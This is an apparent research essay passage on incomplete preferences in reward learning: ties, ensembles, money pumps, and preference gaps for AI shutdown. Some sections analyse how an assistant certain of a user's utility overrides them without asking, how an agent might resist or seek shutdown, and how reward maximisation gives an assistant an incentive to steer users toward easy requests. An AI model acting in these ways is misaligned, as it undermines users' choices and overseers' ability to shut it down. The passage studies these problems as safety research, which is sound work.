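Language models can say that a choice is hard and explain why. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* accepts that a model could in principle learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but doubts that anyone can collect the training data, because the people labelling the choices would have to distinguish a missing preference from indifference and from uncertainty. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, participants rarely confused indifference with not knowing their ranking. This gives some reason for optimism that labellers could make the distinction from indifference, but none that they could make the distinction from uncertainty.

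### A reasonable person who seems to make mistakes

Forced choices also affect whether a machine will let a person overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues study a person who has two utility functions in mind and who, when forced to compare, combines them with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. They prove that such a person looks to the machine like someone who makes random errors, even if the person is fully rational. The probability of choosing x over y is approximately

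Φ(m / (s · |d₁ − d₂|)),

where d₁ and d₂ are x's leads on the two utility functions, m is the average of these leads at the person's usual weight, s is the standard deviation of the weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

In the earlier traveller example, Lisbon scored 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, Lisbon+ scored 8.5 and 5, and Barcelona scored 5 and 8. Suppose the weight on cost averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that it falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time.

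- Against plain Lisbon, Lisbon+ leads by 0.5 on cost and by nothing on architecture. The average lead is 0.25 and the noise is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the traveller picks Lisbon+ practically every time.
- Against Barcelona, Lisbon+ leads by 3.5 on cost and trails by 3 on architecture. The average lead is again 0.25, but the noise is 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.325, so the traveller picks Lisbon+ only about 78% of the time.

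If the discount were smaller and raised the cost score only to 8.1, the second figure would fall to about 57%, but the traveller would still choose the discounted Lisbon trip over the ordinary one every time. A machine designed around a single utility function treats the choices of Barcelona as mistakes.

This matters for Russell's argument that a machine unsure what a person wants has no reason to resist being switched off. Suppose the traveller has already booked Barcelona, and the assistant can switch the booking to Lisbon+, leave it alone, or propose the switch and let the traveller decide. If the assistant is certain that Lisbon+ is worth 6.75 and Barcelona 6.5, and expects the traveller to choose Lisbon+ 78% of the time, then asking is worth

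0.78 × 6.75 + 0.22 × 6.5 ≈ 6.69.

This is less than 6.75, so the assistant switches the booking without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a machine with no uncertainty about a person's utility never does best by deferring to that person if they seem to make errors. But the traveller made no mistake, because keeping Barcelona was consistent with all their preferences.

The result changes if the traveller may decline to compare the cities and the assistant keeps two scores for each option. Switching without asking leads to a holiday with scores of 8.5 and 5. If the assistant asks, the traveller does not find Lisbon+ better and keeps Barcelona, with scores of 5 and 8. Neither outcome beats the other on both scores, so the assistant no longer has a proof that it should act alone. Benavoli and colleagues show that deferring to a rational person is never dominated in this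 version. This removes the assistant's reason for not asking but gives it no positive reason to ask, so an assistant allowed to take any undominated action could still switch the booking.

The more pessimistic result also depends on the machine being certain. In 1,000 simulations, a machine learned a single utility function from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only the best-fitting function never deferred, while machines that kept a range of possible functions sometimes did. Preserving uncertainty can therefore prevent some of the damage from forced comparisons. Ordinary reward models don't preserve it because, as Lambert describes, they typically output one number for each answer. The penalty for asking also has to be small. In the version with a single utility function, a machine that is certain never asks if there is any penalty for asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

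### Recording ties and refusals

The simplest fix is to give people more answers to choose from. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) replaces the usual formula with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, although it had no human-labelled data with ties. *TODO* (2024) trains language models on three kinds of answer instead of two, and starts from a 1967 analysis in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores.

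That dependence causes a problem when the traveller reports a tie between Lisbon and Barcelona. The model gives both cities the same score, so it must make the same prediction for Lisbon+ against Barcelona as for Lisbon+ against Lisbon. Allowing ties records indifference more accurately, but if a person with a gap in their preferences presses the "tie" button, the model still treats them as indifferent.

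Benavoli and colleagues describe a more flexible model, in which people say they cannot choose when two scores differ by less than some threshold. With a threshold of 1 and scores of 0 for Lisbon, 0.6 for Barcelona and 1.2 for Lisbon+, the model correctly predicts that the traveller prefers Lisbon+ to Lisbon but cannot choose between Barcelona and either Lisbon option.

It fails once both cities improve. Let Barcelona+ be a trip with an extra architecture tour, which raises that score from 8 to 8.5. The traveller prefers each improved trip to its original, and with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 still has a gap between each improved trip and the other city. For the model to reproduce this, two things must be true:

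- Lisbon+ leads Lisbon, and Barcelona+ leads Barcelona, by more than the threshold. The two leads add up to more than twice the threshold.
- Lisbon+ leads Barcelona, and Barcelona+ leads Lisbon, by no more than the threshold. These leads add up to at most twice the threshold.

But both sums equal the total score of the two improved trips minus the total score of the two originals, so the sums must be equal. The model describes someone who has trouble noticing small differences, and Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this from having several utility functions in mind.

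GraphDPO, the training method in *Beyond Pairs*, allows for answers that cannot be compared. It sorts a model's answers to a prompt into ranked groups and trains the model to favour answers in higher groups over those in lower ones. Two answers that cannot be compared, such as programs that pass different tests but the same number of them, go into the same group, and the method does not train the model to favour either one. This avoids inventing a ranking between Lisbon and Barcelona. However, the method treats them the same way as tied answers, which also share a group, and anything that ranks above one member of a group ranks above all of them. If Lisbon+ ranks above Lisbon, the method also trains the model to favour Lisbon+ over Barcelona.

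Liu and colleagues note that their formula would also work without ranked groups, so the data could rank Lisbon+ above Lisbon without comparing either to Barcelona. They did not test this version, and it probably wouldn't remove the problem, because a trained model gives every answer some probability whether or not the data rank it. If training raised the score of Lisbon+ and lowered that of Lisbon by equal amounts until they differed by ln 9, Lisbon+ would still end up ln 3 ahead of Barcelona, whose score had not changed. The model would then predict a 75% chance that Lisbon+ is preferred to Barcelona. Liu and colleagues tested GraphDPO on mathematics and programming problems, where it did better than ordinary DPO. These results show that the method works well with answers of equal correctness, but they are only indirect evidence about how it handles missing preferences.

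### Giving each option more than one number

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a richer representation, such as an interval or a list of numbers. An interval seems to suit someone who accepts a range of weights. Over weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the utilities of Lisbon and Barcelona both run from 6.2 to 6.8, and the utility of Lisbon+ runs from 6.4 to 7.1.

The machine then needs a rule for comparing intervals, and the two obvious rules both give wrong answers here. If an option wins only when its whole interval lies above the other's, Lisbon+ does not beat Lisbon, because their intervals overlap, even though its flight is cheaper. If an option wins when both ends of its interval are higher, Lisbon+ beats Barcelona, and the gap in the person's preferences disappears. Both rules fail because an interval does not record which weight produced which number. For example,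 Lisbon+ scores lowest when architecture matters most, which is when Barcelona scores highest.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats rewards as probabilistic and proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case of its model. This is a better way to represent doubt about how good an answer is. But a wide spread of possible scores does not show that a person has a gap in their preferences, for the same reason that high entropy does not.

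Vector-valued rewards, which are lists of numbers, avoid the trouble with intervals by scoring cost and architecture separately. A machine can learn them without being told what the objectives are. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utility functions who could keep several options from a set when none was clearly better. From 100 such choices, their statistical model recovered how each function ranked the options, though not the functions' exact values. The test was easy because the options lay along a single numerical scale and the model was set up to find exactly two functions.

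The freedom to keep several options probably mattered a great deal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that learning the mix requires rankings of three or more answers. A person whose weights shift from choice to choice resembles such a group. If the comparison holds, developers cannot recover the traveller's range of weights from existing pairwise data, however much they have.

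Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that keeping objectives separate only postpones the problem, because the machine still has to pick one of the remaining options when it acts. It can use weights that nobody has justified, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human, which becomes impractical if it has to ask every time. I agree that no way of representing preferences will make the choice by itself. But a machine that can detect when its objectives don't settle a choice is still better than one whose score already hides that choice, because its designers can decide openly what it should do in those cases.

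### Reward models that can disagree

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* proposes using several reward models together, as an ensemble. Engineers normally combine an ensemble's outputs by voting or averaging to get a more accurate result. In this proposal, each member is an ordinary reward model with slightly different weights on the objectives, and the system acts on a preference only when all the members agree. If they rank the options differently, the system reports a hard choice. The members correspond to the jurors in Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison.

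Three ensemble members with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on cost can represent the traveller. They do not all rank Lisbon and Barcelona in the same order, even after the cheaper flight, so the system reports a hard choice both times. If Lisbon's cost score rose to 10, all three would rank it first and the system could book the trip. Unlike the single scores and the intervals, the ensemble gives the right answer in all of these comparisons.

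The paper discusses this idea conceptually and does not test it in practice. It predicts that an ensemble would be slower and more expensive than a single model. A harder problem is how to obtain the different weights. An engineer might train several reward models on the same forced comparisons, each from a different random starting point. The models would disagree where data are scarce, which is a sign of uncertainty. But with plenty of data on the first two comparisons, they would all learn the scores from the worked example, 0 for both cities and 2.2 for Lisbon+, and so agree on a preference that the traveller does not have.

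So the weights have to come from somewhere else, and small errors in them change what the system does. An ensemble whose weights run only from 0.45 to 0.55 would book Lisbon once Lisbon's cost score reached about 8.7, although the traveller's preferences don't settle the choice until the score reaches 9.5. An ensemble with too wide a range would report a hard choice to a traveller who had a clear preference. It would also report one to someone with an exact weight of 0.5 who finds the two cities equally good and would be happy with either.

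## Rules for acting when no option is preferred

An assistant that detects a gap in the traveller's preferences still has to either book something or leave things as they are. It could ask, but the fare may expire while the traveller is asleep. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for acting on incomplete preferences, but they lead to different choices even in a very small case.

Suppose the traveller has a refundable booking for Barcelona, and the assistant can keep it or switch to another city. Only cost and architecture matter, and the acceptable weights on cost again run from 0.4 to 0.6.

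| City | Utility at weight 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona (booked) | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Porto | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Madrid | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

- **Take any option that nothing beats.** This rules out Madrid and permits the other three.
- **Take only an option that is best by some function in the set.** Barcelona comes first at weights up to 0.5 and Lisbon from 0.5 upwards. Porto never comes first, so this rule excludes it.
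- **Keep the status quo unless something beats it.** Truman Bewley attached this rule to his theory of incomplete preferences. The assistant keeps Barcelona.
- **Guard against the worst case.** The assistant books Porto, whose lowest utility is the highest of the four.
- **Randomise.** The assistant tosses a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

The rules agree about Madrid and very little else. Porto is the only choice under one rule and forbidden under another.

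Ryan Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* describes a similar split. A diner who cares about health and taste can choose a delicious pie, a healthy bowl of blueberries, or a cake that is slightly healthier than the pie and slightly tastier than the blueberries. The diner prefers neither alternative to the cake, yet the cake may not come first under any acceptable weighting of health against taste. Excluding the cake seems right, but excluding Porto is harder to justify because it is a better compromise. If the traveller later settles on a weight of 0.4, a booking for Porto will turn out 0.5 worse than the best option, and a booking for Lisbon 0.6 worse.

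Keeping the status quo has some support as a description of how people behave. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with what they have, and why they often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. But the rule gives a lot of power to whoever sets the starting point. If the assistant made the Barcelona booking itself as a placeholder, following the rule would mean the person goes to Barcelona.

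The worst-case rule depends on numbers that the traveller's preferences do not fix. For example, we can add to every city's utility an amount that falls evenly from 1 at weight 0.4 to 0 at weight 0.6. This changes no ranking at any weight, so the new functions represent the same preferences. But Lisbon's worst case is now 6.8, against 6.3 for Porto and 6.2 for Barcelona, so an AI following the rule would book Lisbon.

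The traveller prefers the coin toss to Porto but prefers neither city to Porto, which violates the Negative Dominance axiom. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend such preferences with the example of a job offer. One package pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The other is a gamble with an equal chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts can sensibly prefer the fixed package to the gamble, because it is better on average in both respects, without preferring it to either of the gamble's outcomes. The traveller can prefer the coin toss to Porto for the same reason, since the toss averages 6.5 for both cost and architecture and Porto scores 6.3 for both.

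None of this determines which rule the assistant should use. The set of functions already represents all the traveller's preferences among these cities and gambles on them, and these include no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona that could favour one rule's choice over another's. A few people may have views about the rules themselves, such as a dislike of deciding by coin toss, and an assistant should respect those. For everyone else, the developer's choice of rule adds something that was not in the person's preferences.

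### Take the sugar

Uncertainty about outcomes sharpens the disagreement. The best-known case comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010), and Doody retells it with holidays. You have no preference between a ski holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either one does not change that. Someone tosses a fair coin, which you do not see, to decide which voucher goes into which of two closed boxes. They then add a dollar to the larger box.

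| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski + $1 | Beach + $1 |
| Regular box | Beach | Ski |

The argument for the larger box is that each box gives you an even chance of each holiday, and only one comes with a dollar. Every utility function u in your set prefers more money, so for every one of them

½u(ski + $1) + ½u(beach + $1) > ½u(beach) + ½u(ski).

Hare cautiously favours this answer. He calls it prospectism because it judges an option by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Ralf Bader also defends it in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

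The argument that either box is permissible rests on what the boxes contain. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between the beach and skiing plus a dollar, and you have no preference. If it landed tails, you are choosing between skiing and the beach plus a dollar, and again you have no preference. So you know in advance that you would not prefer the larger box if you could see inside both. It seems strange that being rational should require a preference you would lose by learning more.

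Francis and Gustafsson answer that people cannot always adopt the attitudes they would have if they knew more. Suppose one ticket gives you skiing plus a dollar if a coin lands heads and just skiing if it lands tails, and another ticket does the reverse. You know that you will prefer one of the tickets once you have seen the coin, but you should be indifferent between them now. A defender of the regular box can reply that people should adopt only the *lack* of a preference from their better-informed selves, but must then explain why a lack of preference differs from a preference in this way.

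Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the larger box. If a coin toss decides whether you get an apple or poison, you should not care which side of the coin gives the apple. The same goes for an orange and poison. Using three equally likely states, they prove that you must then also not care which side gives which fruit when the toss is between the apple and the orange, even if you cannot compare the two.

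| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble comes from the one above it by swapping poison with a fruit, which makes no difference to you, so you are indifferent between Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Both give poison in State 3, so that state cannot matter to the comparison. In the remaining states, each is an even gamble between an apple and an orange, but with the fruits reversed. In the holiday case, you may therefore swap the contents of the regular box so that it holds the ski voucher on heads and the beach voucher on tails. The larger box then gives the same holiday as the regular box, plus a dollar, however the coin lands.

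The proof assumes that indifference is transitive and that states with the same outcome can be ignored. Doody raises a different objection, which a case with three equally likely states illustrates. In this case, neither holiday is preferred to the other, even when one comes with an extra $11.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble P | Ski + $10 | Beach | Ski |
| Gamble Q | Ski + $1 | Ski + $11 | Beach + $1 |

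Q gives the same chances as P of the same three prizes, each with an extra dollar, so prospectism requires you to choose Q. Yet P is $9 better in State 1, and in the other states you prefer neither outcome, so you know that P will not turn out worse than Q and might turn out better. Doody finds it implausible that choosing P would be irrational. Francis and Gustafsson show that *requiring* people to prefer gambles like P leads to circular preferences, but this does not refute the weaker claim that people may choose them. Doody proves in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that every decision theory for such cases violates at least one of a handful of plausible constraints.

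An assistant that makes this kind of choice repeatedly has good reason to take the dollar. Over 1,000 such choices, always taking either box yields about 500 holidays of each kind, but always taking the larger one also yields an extra $1,000. The reason is less clear for a single choice, though a traveller would find it hard to complain about the extra dollar.

### The money pump

When a person has a gap in their preferences, a sequence of choices can leave them worse off. Let A be the trip to Lisbon with the cheaper flight, A-minus the same trip with the ordinary flight, and B the trip to Barcelona. The traveller prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each Lisbon trip.

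1. The traveller holds A. Someone offers B in exchange, and the assistant accepts, since the traveller does not prefer A to B.
2. Someone then offers A-minus in exchange for B. The assistant accepts again, since the traveller does not prefer B to A-minus.

The traveller started with the Lisbon trip on the cheaper flight and now has the same trip on the more expensive one. The loss is 0.2 at a weight of 0.4 and 0.3 at a weight of 0.6, so the traveller is worse off according to every function in the set.

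The rule that permits any unbeaten option and the rule that permits any option that is best by some function both allow this loss. An assistant that tosses a coin at each offer suffers it a quarter of the time. The worst-case rule avoids the loss, but only by giving each option a single number, which removes the gap in the traveller's preferences. Keeping the status quo also avoids it but can miss gains. If the traveller starts with A-minus and can reach A only by accepting B first, an assistant that considers one offer at a time refuses B and never gets the cheaper flight.

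In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses sequences like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He accepts that the simple version is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the victim may stop at B. But anyone who makes both swaps has knowingly given up something for nothing, so one of the swaps must be irrational. He argues that it must be the first, because by the second swap A is no longer available and B is no better than A-minus. Whether the first swap is rational cannot depend on what the person does next, so they should refuse it even if they would have stopped at B.

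This yields a principle of precaution, under which an agent should keep what it has if the alternative could leave it with a worse version of the same thing and could not lead to anything it prefers. Gustafsson then builds a sequence in which following this principle causes the loss. The version below uses Lisbon, Barcelona and fees too small to create a preference between the two cities.

| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse |
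|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon, for a €10 fee | You get offer 2 |
| 2 | Lisbon, for a €20 fee | You get offer 3 |
| 3 | Barcelona, free | You get offer 4 |
| 4 | Barcelona, for a €10 fee | You keep Lisbon, free |

The reasoning runs backwards from offer 4, where you have no preference and so might pay €10 for Barcelona. At offer 3, the principle of precaution therefore requires you to take Barcelona while it is free. Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between Lisbon for €20 and free Barcelona, and you might take either. So if you refuse offer 1, you could end up paying €20 for Lisbon, with no chance of getting anything you prefer to Lisbon for €10. This time, your preferences and the principle together require you to accept offer 1 and pay €10 for a trip you could have kept for nothing.

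The argument needs several assumptions. One is that a set of preferences is irrational if it would cause a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Another is that a rational person ignores options they have already passed up, and most of the dispute is about this one. Without this second assumption, a person can resolve to refuse every offer and keep Lisbon.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley rejects the argument. He points out that philosophers use money pumps to support a claim about what rationality requires, whereas AI researchers use them to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. He thinks the prediction rests on an assumption that is probably false, because such agents could follow a simple policy, the Caprice rule, of never choosing anything they prefer less than an option they have already turned down.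 In the simple pump, an assistant that has given up A for B will refuse A-minus. In Gustafsson's longer sequence, someone who has refused free Barcelona will not pay €10 for it, so refusing every offer is safe.

Gustafsson responds to policies of this kind by arguing that the lost option is a sunk cost. The argument has some force as a point about rationality, since it is odd to refuse A-minus only because A used to be available, but it is weak as a prediction about machines. The policy only excludes one of two options between which the agent has no preference, so the agent gives up nothing by following it, and a designer can supply the memory it needs. An assistant acting for a person would have to let that memory expire, however, because the traveller may since have stopped caring about the price of flights.

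The Caprice rule prevents losses but can still miss gains. An assistant that starts with A-minus, and could reach A by way of B, has turned nothing down yet, so the rule lets it keep A-minus. Under Sami Petersen's stronger rule, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the agent compares whole plans and never follows one when another available plan leads to something it prefers. The assistant then cannot keep A-minus, because a plan that ends in A is available. The rule extends a proposal by Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which discards every option to which the agent prefers another available one, and then anything the agent finds exactly as good as a discarded option. Petersen proves that agents who follow the stronger rule neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains under each of the three standard accounts of how agents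 plan ahead. For one account, the proof requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* draws a compatible conclusion from a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari. Bradley argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, if the link between preference and permission is subtler than theorists usually assume. The money pump shows why the link can't simply permit any option that is no less preferred than the alternative. Suppose someone prefers A to A-minus, has no preference between B and either of them, and has already traded A for B. They don't prefer B to A-minus, so the rule lets them trade again, but they would then have A-minus when they could have kept A.

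### Does the gap survive?

An assistant that has switched to Barcelona and now refuses plain Lisbon acts just like one that prefers Barcelona. Critics therefore suspect that an agent following these rules has incomplete preferences in name only. Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for the worry that, over many choices, the agent might come to behave as if its preferences were complete.

Petersen replies that observers should look at which plans were open to the agent at the start. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and anyone can then predict that it will eat. That does not show that it preferred hay, and tomorrow it may head for the water. Petersen also proves limits for agents that do not know which choices lie ahead. Gaps in their preferences can close only if new options appear, and the number of mutually incomparable options then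 limits how far the gaps can close.

In the discussion of Petersen's article, John Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Someone who wants to switch the agent off cares what it does, and it helps them little that it could have picked a different plan. Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and that further rules are needed.

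Wentworth and David Lorell offer another reason to expect gaps to close. *Why not subagents* models incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Such members can gain by making a deal. Suppose the traveller holds Porto and will be offered either Lisbon or Barcelona, with equal probability. The member who gives cost a weight of 0.4 vetoes Lisbon, and the one who gives it 0.6 vetoes Barcelona, so the traveller stays with Porto and each member gets 6.3. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects 6.5, as with the coin toss, and the committee acts as if it preferred both cities to Porto. Petersen's rule would choose the same plan, because every function in the set ranks it above keeping Porto.

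After this deal, the assistant's behaviour still shows a gap between Lisbon and Barcelona, but no longer shows the gaps involving Porto. This seems to illustrate the whole dispute. An agent that remembers and plans can avoid the losses from money pumps, so money pumps do not show that a capable AI must have complete preferences. But avoiding those losses, and taking every gain that uncertainty offers, removes some of the freedom that the gaps left. The remaining freedom is enough for a holiday assistant, provided that it does not treat its pick as a preference or carry it over to next year's booking. Safety proposals need more, because they rely on the machine continuing to have no preference.

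### Gaps in the AI's own preferences

In these proposals, designers deliberately leave gaps in the machine's preferences. Thornley proposed this for shutdown, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem that motivates the idea. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference. An agent with a preference gap between the two outcomes has neither of these reasons to interfere.

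Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a broader use, in which tool-like AI systems have only locally coherent preferences. Suppose an assistant handles two kinds of request. Repeating last year's holiday is easy and earns a reward of 9, while planning a trip for six people through three countries is hard and earns 5. Left alone, the traveller makes each request half the time, and the average reward is 7. If the assistant praises last year's holiday until the easy request comes up 80% of the time, the average rises to 8.2. Even if the nudging makes every trip worse and lowers its reward by 0.5, the average is still 7.7. An assistant trained to maximise total reward therefore has an incentive to steer the traveller towards easy requests. This incentive comes from adding up rewards across contexts, so it would exist even if the reward measured each finished trip accurately and the traveller's underlying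 preferences never changed.

Preferences that are complete only within a context are meant to remove this reason. The assistant ranks all the ways of planning the six-person trip against each other, and does the same for all the ways of repeating last year's holiday, but it has no preference between the two jobs.

The gap alone does not stop the assistant from nudging the traveller. No other plan beats nudging, because some functions in the set assign very high value to easy requests, so an assistant that may take any unbeaten plan may nudge. The designers also need a rule that compares plans one context at a time and rejects any plan that does worse than another in some context and better in none. This rule rejects nudging that reduces value by 0.5 in both contexts, but still allows nudging that doesn't reduce value in either.

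The rule also allows, and even recommends, a cleverer form of steering. Suppose 100 travellers might each make either request. The hard request would go well for 90 of them and badly for 10, and the assistant can tell early on which are which. Without steering, half of each group make the hard request, which gives 45 successes, 5 failures and 50 easy jobs. If the assistant instead steers all 10 of the unlucky travellers and 40 of the other 90 to the easy request, the result is 50 successes, no failures and 50 easy jobs. The share of each kind of request has not changed and the hard requests go better, so the context-by-context comparison favours manipulating people. To do this, an assistant must be able to follow a policy across many conversations, as capable agents probably can.

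Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem differently, by giving obedience to a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. A designer could give the same priority to not steering people, but would first have to define steering in a way that separates it from good advice. Benavoli and colleagues also note that a person's preference for shutdown depends on the instruction they have given, and that this dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

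Most of this is untested. Petersen's theorems describe ideal agents that already have gaps in their preferences and follow the rule exactly, but do not show that training can produce such an agent or keep it that way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose locally coherent preferences as a research topic. It is also uncertain how much less useful such an assistant would be. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably, and an assistant that cannot compare contexts has no basis for spending less time on an easy request so that it can spend more on a hard one. Developers would also have to decide where one context ends and the next begins, for instance when a traveller planning the six-person trip gets tired halfway through and asks what last year's hotel would cost.

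## How preferences change and which of them should count

A traveller planning a six-person trip gets tired halfway through and asks about last year's hotel. They may have changed their mind, or they may only need a break. An assistant that serves someone for years will get many requests like this, and how it should respond depends partly on what kind of change prompted each one.

| Kind of change | Example | Could a fixed preference explain it? |
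|---|---|---|
| New information | A tenant prefers one flat until she learns that there is a nightclub downstairs. | Yes. She wanted quiet all along. |
| Reflection | A man who would give a scarce kidney to the lighter drinker thinks it over and decides that drinking should not count. | Sometimes, if he already held a view that implied this. |
| Adaptation to circumstances | Aneri joins the police and comes to care more about conformity and less about directing her own work. | Only a very abstract one, such as a preference for getting whatever she prefers at the time. |
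| Drift | Fernando wants part of his pension to go to charity, but by retirement he wants his children to have it. | Again, only a very abstract one. |
| Deliberate self-change | Giang, who values only seriousness, spends time with a more light-hearted friend so that he will come to value fun. | In part. His wish to be less serious was there from the start, but his ranking of jokes and serious talk changes. |
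| Transformative experience | A man who likes to spend his evenings with friends becomes a father and would rather spend them with his child. | Only a very abstract one. |

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes Aneri, Fernando and Giang in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). The term in the last row comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls an experience personally transformative if it changes our values (Pettigrew, *Nudging for changing selves*, 2022).

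### How far a fixed preference can stretch

Defenders of preference matching have good reason to look for a fixed preference behind each change, since an assistant could aim at that preference and ignore the rest. Pettigrew accepts this approach for changes of taste. Someone who wants lemon sorbet on Monday and chocolate ice cream on Friday may want a pleasant taste on both days. Pettigrew's brother refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it. His refusal is funny because he really wanted to enjoy his food, and learning to like broccoli would have helped.

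The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used stable tastes to explain even addiction and the effects of advertising. To cover Aneri, though, the fixed preference has to be something like "getting whatever I prefer at the time", and Pettigrew has two objections to that. One concerns Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows she will stop caring about it once it is finished. She would never have what she wants while she wants it, so the theory implies that she should not write the novel, although working towards something she values seems reasonable.

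His other objection is that the theory makes it too easy to give up one's values. Under the theory, if Aneri would be slightly more satisfied as a police officer with new values than as a conservation officer with her present ones, she should join the police, however much she would have to change. An assistant that followed this theory could serve people by making them easier to please. Treating preferences as fixed therefore works badly for choosing a career, though it works well for buying groceries.

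### The same question on different days

Developers usually collect a person's judgements only once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over a period of up to two weeks. Participants saw two imaginary patients at a time and chose which of them should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient:

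- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the kidney
- expected working hours after the transplant
- drinking before diagnosis
- obesity
- past violent crimes

Each session contained 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed three to five sessions, and the results are based on this group.

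Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two facts favoured each patient and four were the same for both. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient.

Participants departed from their own more common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when the facts conflicted. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten, so the highest average rate among participants was more than half the rate expected from guessing.

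Reversals were also more common among people who considered more facts, and somewhat more common among those who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty by estimating each person's weights from their other answers and checking how close the two patients' scores were. They argue from these patterns that the reversals are not just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts more reversals when scores are close, even for someone whose weights never change.

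The shifts in people's weights between sessions are better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The further apart two sessions were, the less the predictions agreed. The correlation between gap and agreement was only −0.12, but slips at a constant rate would not produce this decline, though growing tiredness might.

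The researchers then divided participants by whether their answers to the repeated questions and their fitted models were steady. Both were steady for 147 people and both were unsteady for 153. Another 49 had steady answers but unsteady models, and 55 had the reverse. People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Those who were unsteady in both ways kept using many facts but changed how much weight they gave to each.

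AI models were worse at predicting the choices of people who were unsteady in both ways than of people who were steady in both. For small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers using the Bradley–Terry approach, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, although this model did worse than the personal ones for every group.

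Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone randomly gives their less common answer to a question 20% of the time, a model that always gives the same answer will be wrong at least 20% of the time. But random slips at a constant rate cannot explain all of the error. For people who were unsteady in both ways, the personal models also became less accurate as more questions passed after training, in three of the four sessions used for training.

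The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and doctors making real decisions might change their judgments less. The researchers studied changes over days and expect larger ones over longer periods.

### Change, noise or a gap

A participant who used eight facts in the first session and three in the last may have worked out what matters to them, or may have got bored. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. The choices can look identical in both cases, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. That should help, though people often give a sensible reason for a choice they made carelessly.

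A preferential gap is a third possible explanation. Suppose a participant thinks dependent children and added years of life both matter, and would accept a range of weights for them. One patient has more children and the other would gain more years. The participant can pick one on Tuesday and the other on Thursday without making a mistake or changing their mind, because both choices are acceptable to them on both days. Gaps are most likely when some facts favor one patient and some favor the other, so this explanation predicts the study's main result as well as noise does.

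Asking the same question repeatedly can partly separate these explanations. Someone who changes their mind between the second and third sessions will mostly give one answer before the change and the other after it, and will usually give the same answer if asked twice within a session. Slips and gaps produce mixed answers even within a session.

Telling slips from gaps in preferences requires the small-improvement test. Researchers could add two years of life to one patient's expected gain and see whether participants then choose that patient nearly every time. None of the study's six repeated comparisons was a slightly improved version of another, so the reversals cannot show how many participants had gaps.

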